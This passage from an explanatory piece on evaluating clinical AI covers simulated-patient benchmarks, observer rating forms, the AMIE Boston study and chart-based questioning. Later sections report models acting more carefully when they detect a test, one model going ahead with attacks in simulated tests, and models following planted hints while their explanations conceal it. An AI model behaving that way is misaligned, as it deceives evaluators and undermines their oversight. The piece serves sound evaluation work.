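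But only 13 of the 50 ChatGPT interviews used GPT-4. The researchers hit its limit of 40 messages every three hours and ran the other 37 on GPT-3.5, which did worse. Thirteen interviews are too few to show that GPT-4 was as good as the residents, and both models are now old. The study also shows that a usage cap can change which model is being tested partway through an evaluation.

If a hospital intends to use a system by text chat, it can fairly test the system that way, even if text chat puts doctors at a disadvantage. Instead of comparing the system with doctors, the hospital can set an absolute standard, such as requiring the system to alert the nurse in every scripted heart attack.

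### Software in place of the actors

Actors are expensive, and they get tired. Several research groups have replaced them with language models or dispensed with the patient altogether.

*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 44 cases adapted from practice material for a clinical skills exam that American medical students used to take. The model chooses questions to ask, lists the physical examinations it would do and why, explains its findings to the patient, and gives possible diagnoses. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 62 out of 100, although leading models were then scoring over 90 on multiple-choice medical exams. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between exam knowledge and clinical skill is more informative than the score.

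*MedSP1000* is much larger and more recent. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,638 teaching cases in MedEdPORTAL, an open library of peer-reviewed material for medical schools, and describe it in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*. The model under test plays the doctor, and a second model plays the patient from a script. A third returns examination findings and test results, and moves the case forward when the script allows. An automated examiner then uses the transcript to mark each item on the case's rubric as done or not done. The rubrics contain 24,602 items in total.

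GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, completed 60.4% of the items. The better of two specialised medical models completed 40.0%. No model reached 30% on items about reflecting on its own practice, such as acknowledging an error or the limits of its knowledge.

Liang and colleagues conclude that current models are not reliable enough to integrate safely into clinical practice. The 60.4% score alone can't support that conclusion, because no doctors took the test and nobody set a pass mark. In Rethans's Dutch study, general practitioners performed 72% of the obligatory actions when they knew they were being tested and 55% in their own practices. That study used different cases and a different list of actions, but it shows that 60% on a thorough rubric isn't necessarily a poor result.

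The individual transcripts are more persuasive. In a stroke case, GPT-5.5 ordered the right tests in time and correctly decided to give a clot-dissolving drug, but it gave twice the required first dose of a blood pressure medicine and recorded no discussion of the risks before treatment. In another case, it took a detailed dietary history from a pregnant woman but never told her how much fish was safe to eat.

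Adding copies of the model barely helped. On 100 cases that clinicians had checked, five GPT-5.5 "specialists" who conferred completed 68.0% of items, compared with 67.1% for one working alone. In the case of a two-year-old with altered consciousness, the specialists voted three to two to end the encounter before anyone had checked the child's blood sugar.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, simulates the diagnostic work-up but not the patient. The system coordinates language models to work like a panel of doctors. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain that the system starts with a short case summary, then asks questions or orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A software gatekeeper answers from the full case report and invents a realistic result if the report has none. A judge, also a language model, scores the diagnosis from 1 to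 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

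Those are large differences, and the second is more relevant to ordinary care. But the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they would normally consult about a baffling case. The gatekeeper also gives unusually good information, since it doesn't forget symptoms or get frightened as a patient might. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can choose tests and interpret results, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system can take a history from a person. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

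### Automated examiners

Two experts can read a few hundred transcripts, but an evaluator who wants to run tens of thousands of encounters needs another language model to do most of the marking.

Language models can grade narrow questions well. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024) had models judge from transcripts of 2,027 medical students' recorded OSCE encounters whether the student had summarised the patient's history. GPT-4's agreement with the human graders was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, this was a single yes-or-no item, and an OSCE has many items that are less clear-cut.

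Yao and colleagues compared automated examiners with three medical experts across all four parts of *MedQA-CS*. The figures are correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Part of the encounter | GPT-4 with the experts' average | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Choosing examinations | 0.92 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
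| Explaining findings to the patient | 0.47 | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| Diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

Yao and colleagues attribute GPT-4's 0.47 to the subjectivity of the conversation with the patient, in which the candidate has to answer questions such as "Am I going to die?" However, the experts agreed with one another almost as closely on this part as on the others. Two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.76 and 0.75, so GPT-4 may have been a poor judge of this part. The experts seem to have scored only about ten cases, so all these figures are rough. The choice of examiner clearly matters, since GPT-3.5's scores correlated negatively with the experts' on three of the four parts.

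A high correlation isn't enough for a pass or fail decision. The scores of an examiner who gives everyone 15 points too many will correlate perfectly with a fair examiner's, but that examiner will pass candidates who should fail.

For *MedSP1000*, twelve clinicians reviewed 100 completed encounters and rated how well the simulated patient, the environment and the automated examiner performed, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is reassuring about the patient and the environment, but it is weaker evidence about the examiner than if the clinicians had marked the transcripts without seeing the examiner's marks, because people tend to accept a mark sheet that looks reasonable.

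Models also tend to rate text written by models more highly. During AMIE's development, Google's researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose between management plans from their Gemini-based system and reference plans for the same cases. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that it chose the system's plans 75% to 95% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this partly to bias and used the scores only to compare versions of their own system. Specialists did the rating for the published comparison with physicians.

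A clinic can use an automated examiner for yes-or-no items, such as whether the system asked about allergies or sent the alert. To check the examiner, the clinic should have clinicians blind-mark a sample of transcripts that includes plenty of failures, then count how many dangerous omissions the examiner missed. The examiner should preferably come from a different developer than the system it marks.

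### How simulations mislead

When a model in *MedSP1000* writes that it is listening to the heart, the environment supplies the findings. This tests whether the model can decide when to listen and interpret a murmur, but not whether it can perform the physical examination. The trainee in Holmboe's account who reported a murmur nobody had heard would do well on such a test. The omission hardly matters for a system that only takes histories by chat, but if a system is supposed to replace a consultation, somebody still has to examine the patient, and the evaluation should include that person.

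For most models in *MedSP1000*, encounters with more text scored higher. Liang and colleagues interpret this as careful exploration. They may be right, but a score that credits completed items without penalizing needless ones would produce the same pattern. The referee who had doubted the physicians' transcripts also tried AMIE and complained that it asked a lot of questions, like "a medical student without diagnostic abilities". A patient with chest pain may give up if asked too many questions.

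Some evaluations penalize excess. *MedQA-CS* gives no credit for a repeated question and deducts marks for unnecessary examinations, and each diagnostic test MAI-DxO orders adds to a total cost. Rethans and colleagues divided scores by time for much the same reason. The clinic could limit its intake system to fifteen questions and see whether it still identifies the emergencies.

Simulated patients tend to be more cooperative than real ones. Actors and language models both work from a script, and tend to answer the question they were asked, in full sentences. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Given the scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People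 who talked to the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Those using the models often left out important facts or didn't take up the models' suggestions. When another model played the public, the results did not predict how well people did.

These participants were also acting, and real patients, who can feel the pain they are describing, might do better. Still, the drop is too big for an evaluator to trust a pass rate based only on AI patients. Some of her scripts should have the patient play down the pain, answer a different question, or stop replying for ten minutes. She should also run some of the cases with people who are given a situation to act out but no prepared answers.

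An AI system may do well on simulated consultations partly because it has trained on similar ones. Google trained AMIE on simulated consultations. The cases behind *MedQA-CS* and *MedSP1000* came from public sources, so models may have seen them in training. Medical students cram for OSCEs too, but they also spend years on wards, where cramming helps less. A clinic can write its own cases to avoid this problem, but if the system runs on the vendor's servers, every test sends the vendor a copy. The contract should therefore forbid training on the cases, and the clinic should replace them regularly.

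Simulation lets the evaluator repeat a station far more often than any actor could. Suppose a clinic's intake system fails to alert the nurse in one of every 200 heart attacks. The system would almost certainly pass an OSCE with a single chest-pain station. If the clinic runs the station 5,000 times, varying the patient's age, her spelling and when she mentions her arm, it should see about 25 failures and can review each one. The clinic has to run these tests with the same settings that patients will get. Liang and colleagues turned off the models' randomness to make their results reproducible, but this also hides how much a model's behaviour varies between runs.

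The clinic needs many different cases as well as many runs of each, because testing the system on five thousand simulated patients with chest pain doesn't show how it handles a stroke. It could use AI patients for most cases and actors for perhaps fifty, including every kind of emergency on its list. If the system misses an emergency with an actor that it always caught with the AI patient, the AI patient's script probably needs rewriting, and the clinic should rerun those cases before anyone relies on the pass rate.

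## Observing AI in real encounters with rating scales

Before the clinic relies on its intake system, a clinician has to watch it with real patients, because actors can't show how it will handle someone who is frightened, in pain or typing with one hand. Supervisors have watched medical trainees this way since the 1990s, using the mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX).

### How the mini-CEX works

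Suppose a resident sees a patient with back pain while her supervisor watches for 15 to 20 minutes. She takes a history, examines the patient and explains what she thinks is wrong. The supervisor then scores her on a short form and tells her what to do differently next time. The observer is usually a faculty member, according to *The utility of mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (mini-CEX)*, and programmes often want several observers to rate several encounters over a course.

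The form covers seven domains. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, which used the form to score medical students, lists them as interviewing, physical examination, professionalism, clinical judgement, counselling and communication, organisation and efficiency, and overall competence. The observer scores each domain from 1 to 9, or leaves it blank if she saw nothing to judge it by. In the original version, 1 to 3 is unsatisfactory, 4 to 6 satisfactory and 7 to 9 highly satisfactory. The version used in the AI feedback study labels a 4 "marginal", so a 4 is a less favourable rating there than on the original form.

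Some programmes also control which encounters count. The Australian College of Rural and Remote Medicine requires nine formative mini-CEXs, as *Fellowship of the Australian College of Rural & Remote Medicine (FACRRM) Assessment* explains. At least five must include a physical examination, each of a different organ system, and the nine must cover a reasonable range of ages and types of consultation.

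### How raters go wrong

Supervisors tend to be generous. When Swiss educators piloted the original scale, they saw grade inflation and scores that bunched together. *The influence of students' prior clinical skills and context characteristics* describes the ten-point scale that replaced it, which runs from great to little need for improvement. Presumably supervisors find it easier to tell students that they have something to improve than to tell them that they are unsatisfactory. In Australia, 606 candidates took the rural college's pass-or-fail mini-CEX between 2008 and 2017, and 91% passed. The candidates may have been well prepared, and the college dropped the pass-or-fail version for logistical reasons, not because of the pass rate.

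Raters also let one impression of a student affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. A student who takes a thorough history but can't suggest a plausible diagnosis should get a high score in one domain and a low score in another. In practice, the domain scores rise and fall together. *Variability and dimensionality of students' and supervisors' mini-CEX scores* cites studies in which a single underlying factor accounted for the variation in all seven domain scores, so the seven may give no more information than one score would.

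This makes some of the published reliability figures hard to interpret. *Comparison of the effect of 360° versus two-dimensional virtual reality video* cites a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75 for the mini-CEX. Alpha measures how closely scores on a form's items correlate, so a halo effect would raise it. The article also cites an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect consistency, and correlations of 0.26 to 0.86 with other measures of competence. Observers clearly agree to some extent, but their agreement doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

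### The 2023 version for language models

In *LLM-Mini-CEX*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the mini-CEX form for language models that hold diagnostic conversations. Over three rounds of consultation with experts, they removed physical examination and laboratory tests, which a text chat can't include, and merged items that overlapped. Their form has 4 primary items (interviewing skills, humanistic care, diagnosis and treatment, and overall clinical competence), divided into 26 secondary items. Three of the secondary items are the possible overall grades, which leaves 23 behaviours to check, such as asking about past illnesses, avoiding jargon and responding properly to an emergency.

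Shi and colleagues compared four models, all now obsolete, by having people play patients from 18 written descriptions and experts score the conversations. Every model was asked the same follow-up questions. GPT-4 received 96% of the available points for humanistic care but only 35% for interviewing, because the models hardly asked the patients anything. The gap suggests that raters can judge kindness separately from thoroughness if the rating form covers specific behaviour.

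To save labour, Shi and colleagues also trained a model to play the patient and had ChatGPT do the scoring. ChatGPT judged manners well but was bad at judging medicine. On the item about emergencies, it agreed with the experts in 87% of 500 test conversations. But the reported precision and recall imply that ChatGPT gave credit for handling an emergency in 72 conversations, and the experts gave credit in only 7 of those.

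Despite its name, this adaptation belongs at Miller's "shows how" level, along with the OSCE. It isn't workplace observation, because nobody was ill, no clinician had to decide whether to step in, and nobody's care depended on the answers. It also has no equivalent of the supervisor's feedback. Google's researchers later used other rating forms from medical training, including one from a British exam for doctors and a patient questionnaire from the General Medical Council, to rate conversations with real patients.

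### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The results came out in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, then listed possible diagnoses and, if asked, next steps to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

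A physician watched every chat live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's own camera and microphone were off. Seven physicians took turns, with instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
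- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read all the transcripts.

No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors added something three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Reports on the *Lancet* version give higher counts. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five conversations in which doctors added clinical information, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. A doctor also rated one conversation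 "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but it's compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. AMIE had become slow after 50 encounters, so the researchers switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of performance. An evaluator who treats each configuration as a separate candidate has only about 50 encounters for each, and either could need stopping in up to 6% of chats. None of the patients turned out to need emergency care, so the study provides no evidence on whether AMIE would send someone having a heart attack to hospital.

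To check AMIE's diagnoses, three physicians reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, first for 56% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, in its top three for 75% and in its top seven for 90%. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98, so for many of those AMIE was being compared with a doctor's best guess about a condition that got better by itself.

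Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute this difference to context, since AMIE couldn't read the patient's records or examine anyone, and the clinicians knew how their own clinic worked. That's plausible, since a doctor who can feel a patient's abdomen may not need to order a scan.

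The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The clinicians could read AMIE's transcript before making their own plans, so their work partly included AMIE's. The blinding worked only partly, since raters guessed the source of a plan or diagnosis in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. Even so, the result is more informative than those of the earlier trials in which AMIE beat physicians, because this time the physicians saw patients as they normally do, and AMIE's advantage disappeared.

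The clinicians mostly liked having the history. They filled in a survey for 44 cases in which they had read the transcript or summary. They found it helpful for preparation in 75% of those cases and thought it may have changed what they did in 57%. In another 16 cases, they hadn't had a chance to read it. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor's supervision, because a doctor supervised every chat.

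The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. A larger trial may show this. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced in February that Google and Included Health, an American healthcare company, would randomise consenting patients across the country and compare the AI with standard practice. The trial was then awaiting ethics approval. Google said in June that the trial had launched, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described it in August as ongoing. As of early December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have published any results.

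### Scoring the help a system needs

Many mini-CEX forms, including the Swiss scale, ask the supervisor to judge a trainee against what is normal for her stage of training. The supervisor therefore has to recall what trainees at that stage can usually do, and two supervisors who agree about the consultation may disagree about the typical trainee. Supervisors can more easily say whether they had to step in. In 2014, Weller and colleagues reported in *Can I leave the theatre?* that ratings of trainee anaesthetists became more reliable when supervisors scored how much supervision the trainee needed.

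An AI system has no stage of training. The Boston clinicians likened AMIE's transcripts and summaries to those of a third-year medical student, while its supervisors called it a "resident-level" tool. If a scale required raters to choose between those two levels, the same conversation would get very different scores depending on their choice.

The clinic with the intake system could therefore use a form that rates how much help the system needed. A nurse would fill it in while following the chat live, recording only what happened in that encounter. The five supervision levels are a separate scale that describes what the system may do in future.

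The observer records the date, their name, the system version, and the patient's age group and reason for booking. They should stop the chat and take over if the patient mentions harming themselves or someone else, is distressed by the chat, or asks for a person. They should also take over if the patient reports anything on the emergency list and the system has not responded by its next message, if the system carries on with a patient who falls under an exclusion, or if they think continuing could cause harm. If they think the patient is in immediate danger, they should not wait for the system's next message. Each row is scored 3 if the system needed no help, 2 if the observer corrected or added something that would not have changed care, 1 if the correction or addition could have changed care, and 0 if the observer took over. The observer leaves a row blank if it did not arise and quotes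 the message behind any score below 3.

| Domain | Example of a 3 | Example of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | I would have asked nothing more | I had to ask whether a patient with a head injury took blood thinners |
| Recognising urgency | It sent an alert when I would have, or rightly sent none | I had to ask the question that revealed an urgent problem |
| Communication | The patient understood the questions and checked the summary | The patient misread a question about allergies and I had to ask it again |
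| Respect for privacy | It accepted a refusal to answer | It pressed for an answer and the patient stopped giving details until I reassured them |
| Staying within the task | It gave no diagnosis, reassurance or advice | It said the problem was probably minor and I had to correct it |
| Accuracy of the summary | Every statement matches the transcript | It left out a medicine and I had to add it |

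Before opening the summary, the assessor writes down how urgent they think the case is and the three facts the clinician most needs. Afterwards, the assessor records what should change, who will change it, and which test case will show whether the change worked.

Software can help score some of these rows. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes the version of AMIE that was barred from giving individual medical advice, in which a separate program checked every reply for such advice. The nurse should still score that row, because the checker can make mistakes.

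Suppose a 61-year-old man has booked about a cough. In his third message he mentions that he has been sleeping in an armchair. The system asks whether he is coughing anything up, then moves on to his allergies. The nurse knows that people with heart failure often sleep upright because they can't breathe lying down, so she asks about that and learns that his ankles are swollen too. She arranges for someone to see him that day. The system gets a 1 for gathering information, a 1 for recognising urgency and a 3 in the other four rows.

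The clinic should read the transcripts behind his lowest scores rather than rely on his average, which looks fine at 2.3 out of 3. A polite and orderly conversation like this one might have earned a 7 on a nine-point scale. The same form, which rates how much help was needed, would also have caught the two Boston conversations in which a supervisor asked about a possible emergency or explained when to seek emergency care. Neither counted as a safety stop, but both would probably score 1.

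### What the observer misses

The nurse can only record errors she notices, and a fluent system's errors are harder to notice. A supervisor can look for errors where a nervous student hesitates, but a language model can write a wrong date of surgery as smoothly as a right one. In Boston, the reviewing physicians rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four questions both groups answered. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the physicians' ratings may partly reflect what they know about how much routine history-taking misses. The supervisors warned that clinicians could rely on AMIE too much or fixate on its suggested diagnoses.

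That's why the nurse has to commit to her own view on the form before she reads the summary. The clinic can also measure how much its observers miss by planting errors in old transcripts and having the observers score them. If they catch only about a third, as faculty did in the video experiment that Holmboe describes, then three corrections in 100 live chats suggest about nine errors. Until the clinic has done this, a month without corrections could mean either that the system made no errors or that the nurse missed them.

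The patients who agree to take part can also make a system look better. During the Boston study, the practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits, and 100 patients completed a chat. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't speak English as their primary language or had only a phone to chat on. More than half of all urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. The supervisors said older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complex histories. Such histories are probably among the hardest to take, and the study had too few of them.

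Screening at booking missed two patients with a pregnancy-related or mental health concern. The concern came up during the chat because the reason on their booking wasn't what they wanted to discuss. More such patients will reach an intake system once the researchers' phone calls and consent forms are gone. The clinic should record who declines and why, and observe enough older patients before extending the system to them. Randomisation won't solve this selection problem in Google's larger trial, since patients still have to consent before the researchers assign them to a group.

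Feedback is the part of the mini-CEX that transfers worst to AI, because a system may not learn from it. The Boston supervisors gave their corrections to the patients, who needed them. At the clinic, the nurse's comment has to reach someone who can change the prompt. That person then has to check for side effects, because telling the system to ask about sleep may make it spend less time on something else.

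Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published the same year by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed someone was evaluating them than when they didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

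Those experiments weren't about taking histories, and the Boston researchers didn't test whether AMIE could detect that it was in a study. But a simulated patient who describes a heart attack in complete sentences is fairly easy to spot, and a model might be more careful with him than with a real patient who types "chest bit funny". Observing real encounters helps with this problem, provided nothing in the prompt or the chat mentions the observer. The patient will usually know about the observer, though. The Boston patients did, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

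The clinic can check for both effects once the nurse stops watching live. It can compare the watched and unwatched chats for how many questions the system asks, how often it alerts the nurse and how often it hands over an excluded patient. If the numbers differ, either the patients or the system may have changed. To find out which, the clinic can rerun the opening messages of some unwatched chats, with the patients' permission and without their names, and add the wording of a formal test to the prompt. If the system now asks about chest pain when it didn't before, its earlier test scores were probably too high.

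## Questioning AI about its own cases

A nurse watching a clinic's AI intake system can see that it asked a man with a cough about his allergies but not about his sleep. She can't see why. Supervisors have the same problem with trainees, so they open the patient's record afterwards and ask the trainees to explain their choices.

### How the interview works

*A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017) describes chart stimulated recall as a case-based interview that medical educators and certifying bodies use to assess clinical decisions. It originated at McMaster University in Canada. According to *Defining the effect and mediators of two knowledge translation strategies*, a trained evaluator combines the interview with a chart audit, then rates the clinician's reasoning on a form written for the purpose.

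The British version is case-based discussion. *Case-Based Discussion in United Kingdom General Practice Training* (Rauf, 2021) explains that trainee GPs choose a case from their own practice, present it to their trainer and say which parts they want to discuss. That suits coaching, but trainees who choose their own cases can leave out the ones that went badly. Norcini and Burch describe a stricter version, in which the trainee brings two records and the assessor picks one. An evaluator of an AI system can draw cases at random from the log and add every case in which a clinician overrode the system.

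When a resident has ordered a CT scan for a breathless patient, the assessor might ask why she chose it, what else she considered, and what finding would have changed her mind. These questions can reveal a right answer reached for a wrong reason, which an observer would probably miss. For example, a student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium will often be right, but an assessor who asks what the patient's heart tracing showed may discover that the student never looked at it.

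Scores become more reliable with more discussions and more assessors, as *Can case-based discussions in a group setting be used* reports, and using several assessors also reduces the effect of one supervisor's friendship with the trainee. *Current Trends and Opportunities for Competency Assessment in Pharmacy Education* adds that reliability often depends on the assessor's training, and that each discussion covers one case at one point in time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) covers a related task, scoring the reasoning in doctors' written notes, and cites intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 for one form and 0.84 for its revised version. The wording of the form may therefore matter a good deal.

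*Defining the effect* cites studies that found chart-stimulated recall valid for doctors and for occupational therapists. Assessors often combine it with other tools. In *Composite Reliability of Workplace Based Assessment of International Medical Graduates*, Nair, Moonen – van Loon and colleagues (2021) used case-based discussion, the mini-CEX and multisource feedback together to assess more than 250 doctors who had trained abroad. These studies don't show that patients do better when their doctor explains herself well, and Gray and colleagues found that residency ratings did not predict patient outcomes, which is a reason for caution.

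### What the interview takes for granted

An assessor who asks "why did you order this test?" assumes that the answer reflects how the candidate made the decision. Jiang and colleagues argue that tools for assessing clinical reasoning generally make this assumption and that it was "already under strain" for human authors.

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can accurately report the reasons for their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. A doctor explaining a past decision also reconstructs part of it, with help from her notes and from knowing how the patient fared.

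A doctor questioned about a past case was at least there when it happened. A language model asked about yesterday's case in a new chat usually has only the record, and it writes an explanation that fits. In the original chat it also has its earlier words, but not a record of the computation that produced them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is closer to thinking aloud, which *Clinical Reasoning* lists as a separate assessment method from chart-stimulated recall.

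Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be faithful without being medically correct, or the reverse, so the evaluator should score the two separately. She can't judge faithfulness by reading the explanation.

An interview about what a system should do has a similar weakness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack in simulated tests even though it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people.

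### Whether models mention what changed their answers

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

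Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as an opinion from the user or an answer in the question's metadata. Acknowledgement of the hints ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The models' family and training predicted the rate better than their size did. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

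Whether the evaluator reads the models' reasoning or only their final answers matters more. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87% of their reasoning texts but only about 29% of their final answers. Clinicians usually see only the final answer, so an evaluator should ask the vendor for the full reasoning text, though some vendors withhold it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical questions from MedQA and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the hinted option most of the time.

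| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as an instruction. The explanations are more worrying for a clinic, because most gave no sign that the hint had influenced the answer. Similarly, a system could adopt the diagnosis from a referral letter marked "known migraine", then justify it from the symptoms. Claude was more open about the hint's influence, but it followed wrong hints about as often as the other two.

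### Whether the stated reasons affect the answer

Another approach is to remove a model's stated reason from the question and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out those quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

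These figures may understate how much the reasoning matters. If a patient has crushing chest pain, sweating and an abnormal heart tracing, a heart attack is still the probable diagnosis when the sweating is deleted from the case. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection to Afolabi's test, because deleting one step can't show whether the model never used that reason or the remaining facts made it redundant.

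Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), and that the more consistently a model answered a question, the less its stated concepts seemed to matter. They conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of good reasoning. But the pattern could also arise because a model that wavers between two answers will often switch after a deletion, whatever the researchers deleted. In the paper's worked example, one of the concepts credited with driving the answer is DiGeorge syndrome, which does not appear in the printed case, so there was apparently nothing to delete. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the answer changes when she reruns the case unaltered.

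In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited details instead of deleting them. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention, the model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute kind and gave the same answer. Across the open models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

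Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually fine. But the reasoning didn't mention the new fact, even to dismiss it, which is worrying. Most of these models were small, and their rates ranged from 26% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

Models also struggle when an assessor asks what would have changed their answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models had to alter a case just enough to change the correct answer, and only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. More than half of the failures left the correct answer unchanged. Others changed far more of the case than necessary, or restated the new answer without changing any clinical facts.

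Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose an explanation that would fit any answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses to the same question. When a model reached opposite conclusions, its reasoning steps were still 96% as similar as when it reached the same conclusion both times. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed with its answer.

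Explanations are still useful. If a system writes that a potassium of 6.3 is safe, the evaluator has found a problem, whether or not that claim affected its decision. Bolla and colleagues suggest treating explanations as hypotheses about the system's reasoning. This seems right, because an evaluator can test a hypothesis.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to check a model's account against its internal computation. Anthropic has used a method called natural language autoencoders to train Claude to translate its numerical internal activity into readable text. The company says its interpretability techniques make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. But a model also writes the translation, so the translation could be wrong too.

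A hospital could treat a translation as a lead. If the translation suggests that the model relied on the referral letter, the evaluator can remove the letter and rerun the case. She can do this without access to the model's internals, but producing a translation requires that access. The vendor usually controls it, so she will rarely be able to produce one herself.

### Changing one fact in the chart

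An assessor can't have a doctor repeat a past decision as if the blood result had been different, but can easily do this with software. Suppose the clinic also has an AI system that reads patients' records and recommends whether to renew their prescriptions, subject to a doctor's approval. A 72-year-old woman with heart failure asks for more spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Monday's blood test shows a normal potassium of 4.4, and a note from last month says "potassium fine".

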